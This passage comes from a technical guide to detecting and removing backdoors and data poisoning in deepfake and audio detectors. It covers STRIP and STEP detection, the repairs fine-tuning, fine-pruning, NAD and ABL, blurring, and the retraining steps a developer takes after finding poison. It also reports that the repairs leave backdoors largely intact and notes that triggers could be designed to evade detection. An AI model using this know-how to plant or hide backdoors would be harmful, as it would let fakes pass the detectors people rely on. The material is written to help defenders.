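A developer can also try to catch the trigger when an attacker uses it. STRIP, an older method, blends each incoming image with clean images and measures how much the model's predictions vary. A strong trigger still works after blending, so the prediction stays the same. When Han and colleagues tried STRIP on their backdoored detectors, it separated images with several older triggers from clean images fairly well, but predictions for images with the natural triggers varied about as much as those for clean images.

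Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, start from the observation that some audio triggers are unusually robust and others unusually fragile. Their method makes 26 extra queries for each recording:

1. It applies 11 changes that leave the speech understandable, such as noise, echo, filtering and a different speed, and notes whether each one changes the model's answer. Answers that depend on a fragile trigger change often.
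2. It mixes the recording with other speech at three strengths, five times each, and records how often the answer changes. Answers that depend on a robust trigger hardly change.
3. Two one-class models, trained only on clean recordings, score how unusual each set of results is.
4. A weighted average combines the scores, with more weight for the one that varies less on clean recordings.

STEP averaged an AUROC of 97.9% across seven backdoor attacks on a speaker recognition model, compared with 90.4% for STRIP. Both kinds of change were necessary. Mixing alone reached only 57% on a trigger based on emotional tone, while the other changes alone reached 94%. Two methods designed for images did no better than chance. One scales the input, which has no effect on audio models that normalise the volume.

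STEP missed an average of 4.5% of triggered recordings and flagged 4.5% of clean ones at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. If one incoming recording in 1,000 carried a trigger, only about 2% of the flags would be correct. A flag can justify further checks, but rejecting every flagged recording would block too many genuine ones.

Wang and colleagues tested speaker recognition and spoken commands, and a detector of synthetic speech would need a different kind of mixing. Mixing two speakers often changes the output of a speaker recognition model. But a mixture of two genuine recordings is still genuine, so a deepfake detector should still classify it as real, even without a trigger. Mixing each incoming file with known fakes might work better, since a recording that is still classified as real would then stand out. The same applies to STRIP on images. An attacker who knows the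 method might also design a trigger that behaves normally under both kinds of change. Wang and colleagues leave this possibility for future work.

### Testing fresh fakes by source

Mislabelled training data can cause errors without a trigger, and the simplest way to find them is to test the detector on new fakes. The developer makes these by running every generator represented in the training set on verified real faces, then measures the share that the detector misses at its operating threshold. The developer compares this share with the result for a detector trained only on trusted data, or for an earlier version of the suspect detector.

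Suppose that comparison detector misses 5% of a generator's fakes, or about 15 in a test of 300 fresh ones. If a tenth of that generator's images in the suspect detector's training data were labelled "real" and the detector reproduces those errors, it should miss about 43, far more than chance variation would explain. Testing 300 fakes from each of 40 generators would cost $420 at the earlier price of $0.035 per image.

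The fakes should also cover unusual faces, such as young people with very broad smiles. A separate result for each combination of features could reveal a natural trigger that an average over a generator's typical output would hide.

When the training files are available, the developer can also test each contributor. One option is to average the fine detail of the contributor's "real" images, which can reveal a fixed trigger, as described earlier. The developer then adds this average to new fakes and checks whether the detector starts accepting them. The developer should run the same test on a detector that never trained on that contributor's files, because some patterns also fool clean detectors.

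### Four repairs

Fine-tuning continues training the suspect detector on a small clean set, in the hope that it will forget the backdoor, as networks often forget skills that new training does not use. But in the simple model of a backdoor described earlier, only samples with the trigger change the backdoor's strength $b$, and clean data contains no such samples. Any forgetting must therefore be a side effect of changes to weights that the trigger shares with ordinary features.

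Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that clean images rarely activate. The developer runs clean images through the detector, ranks the neurons in its last convolutional layer by their average activation, removes the least active ones, and fine-tunes the pruned detector.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the suspect detector. The developer fine-tunes one on clean data to serve as the teacher, then trains the other, the student, on the same data to give correct answers and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. If $a_l^T$ and $a_l^S$ are maps of how strongly each part of the image activates layer $l$ in the teacher and the student, the student minimises

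$$L=\ell(F_S(x),t)+\beta\sum_l\lVert a_l^T(x)-a_l^S(x)\rVert$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second goal. A teacher that still has the backdoor may pass it on.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) requires the training data, unlike the other three repairs. It assumes that networks learn poisoned samples unusually fast:

1. Train for a short time and record each sample's loss.
2. Isolate the samples with the lowest loss.
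3. Continue training on the others.
4. Unlearn the isolated samples by changing the weights to raise their loss instead of lowering it.

Rare legitimate samples usually have a high loss, so ABL should seldom isolate them. It is more likely to isolate easy samples by mistake, such as fakes from an old generator that leaves strong traces.

### Results on deepfake detectors

Liang and colleagues tried all four repairs on SBI, the self-blending detector, after poisoning it with their shift-sensitive pattern. Yuan and colleagues tried them against their own trigger, apparently on a ResNet detector.

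| Repair | BD-AUC (Liang and colleagues) | Ordinary AUC | Clean-label ASR (Yuan and colleagues) | Accuracy | Dirty-label ASR (Yuan and colleagues) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 92.1% | 96.6% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.2% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 85.3% | 91.7% | 89.0% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 97.2% |
| NAD | 86.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 97.3% | 100% | 98.7% |
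| ABL | 81.2% | 91.1% | 84.2% | 98.7% | 100% | 98.3% |

None of the repairs came close to removing a backdoor. On SBI, triggered fakes still averaged 12 to 17 out of 100, compared with 51 to 59 for the same fakes without the trigger. ABL achieved the best result in either study, reducing the clean-label ASR to 84%, but about five in six triggered fakes would still get through. The repairs had almost no effect on the dirty-label attacks, in which the trigger makes the detector classify real faces as fake.

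When fine-pruning, both teams removed 99% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. The detectors remained accurate and the backdoors kept working, so the triggers can't have depended mainly on neurons in that layer that are inactive on clean images. Han and colleagues also found that their natural triggers survived fine-pruning. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report how many of the samples that ABL isolated were poisoned, so it is unclear whether ABL failed to isolate the poisoned samples or failed to unlearn the backdoor.

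The teams that designed the attacks ran both tests, and they had little reason to tune the repairs carefully. The three repairs that use fine-tuning had only 5% clean data, and a developer with a large verified set might do better. The tests also provide almost no evidence about filters such as SPECTRE or SCR, since ABL was the only method tested that tried to find poisoned training samples. No newer repair appears to have done better on a deepfake detector.

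Independent tests on other images are somewhat more encouraging, but inconsistent. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested 15 defences. On CIFAR-100, NAD lowered the average ASR to between 20 and 33%, depending on the poisoning rate. On the much larger ImageNet-1K, NAD and ABL ruined the model's ordinary accuracy. When the team repeated one experiment ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so differences of a few points in the table above may be due to chance.

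Meta-Sift, which selects clean samples before training, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. It kept accuracy at about 71% and the attack success rate at no more than 0.7%. This favours retraining on clean data over repairing the old model, although the ImageNet tests included no clean-label attack. On CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift stopped a clean-label attack only by reducing accuracy to below 10%. Abad and colleagues used every method's default settings, so their results probably understate what the methods could achieve with careful tuning.

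A repair has a better chance of working if the developer knows the trigger. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes the repair method that goes with Neural Cleanse, in which the developer adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them. For a deepfake detector, these images would include verified fakes that carry the trigger and are labelled "fake". In the simple model, each of these fakes pushes $b$ down, which ordinary clean data can't do. The method is a promising stopgap when investigators have recovered the real trigger, but a poor reconstruction may leave much of the backdoor in place.

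Fine-tuning can also do harm, because *Poison-then-Hide* describes a backdoor in pretrained vision networks that becomes active only after fine-tuning. A developer who builds on a pretrained network should therefore repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning, even if the original network passed them.

### Blurring and other preprocessing

The developer can also alter every incoming file to damage any trigger in it, which leaves the detector itself unchanged. Strong Gaussian blur nearly cancelled the trigger of Yuan and colleagues, but a low ASR after blurring doesn't prove that the detector still works. A detector that called every blurred face fake would also have a clean-label ASR of zero. Yuan and colleagues give no figure for how blur affects the detector's accuracy.

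The cost could be high, because blur removes all fine detail, including the traces of forgery. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 2$ pixels leaves less than 1% of the strength of a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, compared with 29% at 8 pixels and 73% at 16. A detector that looks for regular patterns in fine detail could lose most of its evidence. One that shrinks a 512-pixel face to 224 pixels would lose less, because shrinking already removes patterns that repeat more often than about once every 4.6 pixels.

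Other changes can also harm the detector or fail against some triggers. JPEG compression hurt Liang and colleagues' detector almost as much as it weakened their trigger. Rotating images by 10 degrees did less harm to the detectors that Han and colleagues tested, whose accuracy stayed above 98%. But rotation works against a corner patch and not against natural triggers, and it only reduced the ASR of a warping trigger from 98% to 63%. The developer would also have to rotate the face after the extractor has aligned it, because alignment would undo an earlier rotation.

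*SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a more selective method for speech recognition. It looks for suspicious recordings with a modified version of STRIP, then uses an autoencoder to suppress the parts of the sound that seem to belong to a trigger. A synthetic speech detector may need some of those parts as evidence, so the method would need to be tested on such detectors before anyone relied on it for them.

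Preprocessing is usually safer as a second check. The detector scores both the original file and a slightly blurred copy, and a reviewer examines any file whose verdict changes from "real" to "fake" after blurring. Blur normally hides forgery traces, so this change is unexpected and may mean the blur removed a trigger. Before adopting the check, the developer should measure how often it flags verified real files from each camera and platform.

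### What to do after discovering poison

Because the known repairs are unreliable, the safest response is to train a new detector without the suspect data. The order of the steps matters because a backdoored detector can add more poison to its own training set.

1. **Stop feedback labels.** Many systems reuse the detector's verdicts or users' reports as labels for new training data. A backdoored detector would add triggered fakes to the "real" class, so the developer should pause all automatic additions first. The suspect files and the current weights should be kept as evidence, in storage that the training system can't read.

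2. **Return to an earlier dataset version.** The right version is the last one from before the suspect source first contributed, which may be months before anyone noticed a problem. If the trigger is known and the developer has saved 16 successive detectors, testing the middle one and then halving the remaining range finds the first affected version in about four tests. An earlier detector that passes can replace the current one in the meantime, although it will miss more fakes from recent generators.

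3. **Trace the source.** The provenance records show what else came from the same account, domain or supplier. The developer should set aside all of it, including files without a visible trigger, because contrast images and correctly labelled files can be part of an attack. A file whose hash has changed since intake points to an intruder in the storage system, and then the developer has to replace the stolen credentials before restoring any data. Confirmed poisoned samples can also serve as references for SAGE in a search for similar files from other sources.

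4. **Retrain.** Training should start from the original pretrained network or from scratch, since weights from the poisoned detector may carry the backdoor into the new one. If the pretrained network itself is suspect, the developer has to replace it too. Verified fakes made in-house can fill the gaps that the removed source leaves.

5. **Retest.** The new detector should face fresh fakes from every generator, with and without the known trigger, and verified real files from each group. A clean detector that never trained on the suspect source shows how much of the remaining ASR comes from the pattern itself. Once the new detector passes, the developer should use it to rescore the files that the old one accepted while the poison was active, and correct any published verdicts that change.
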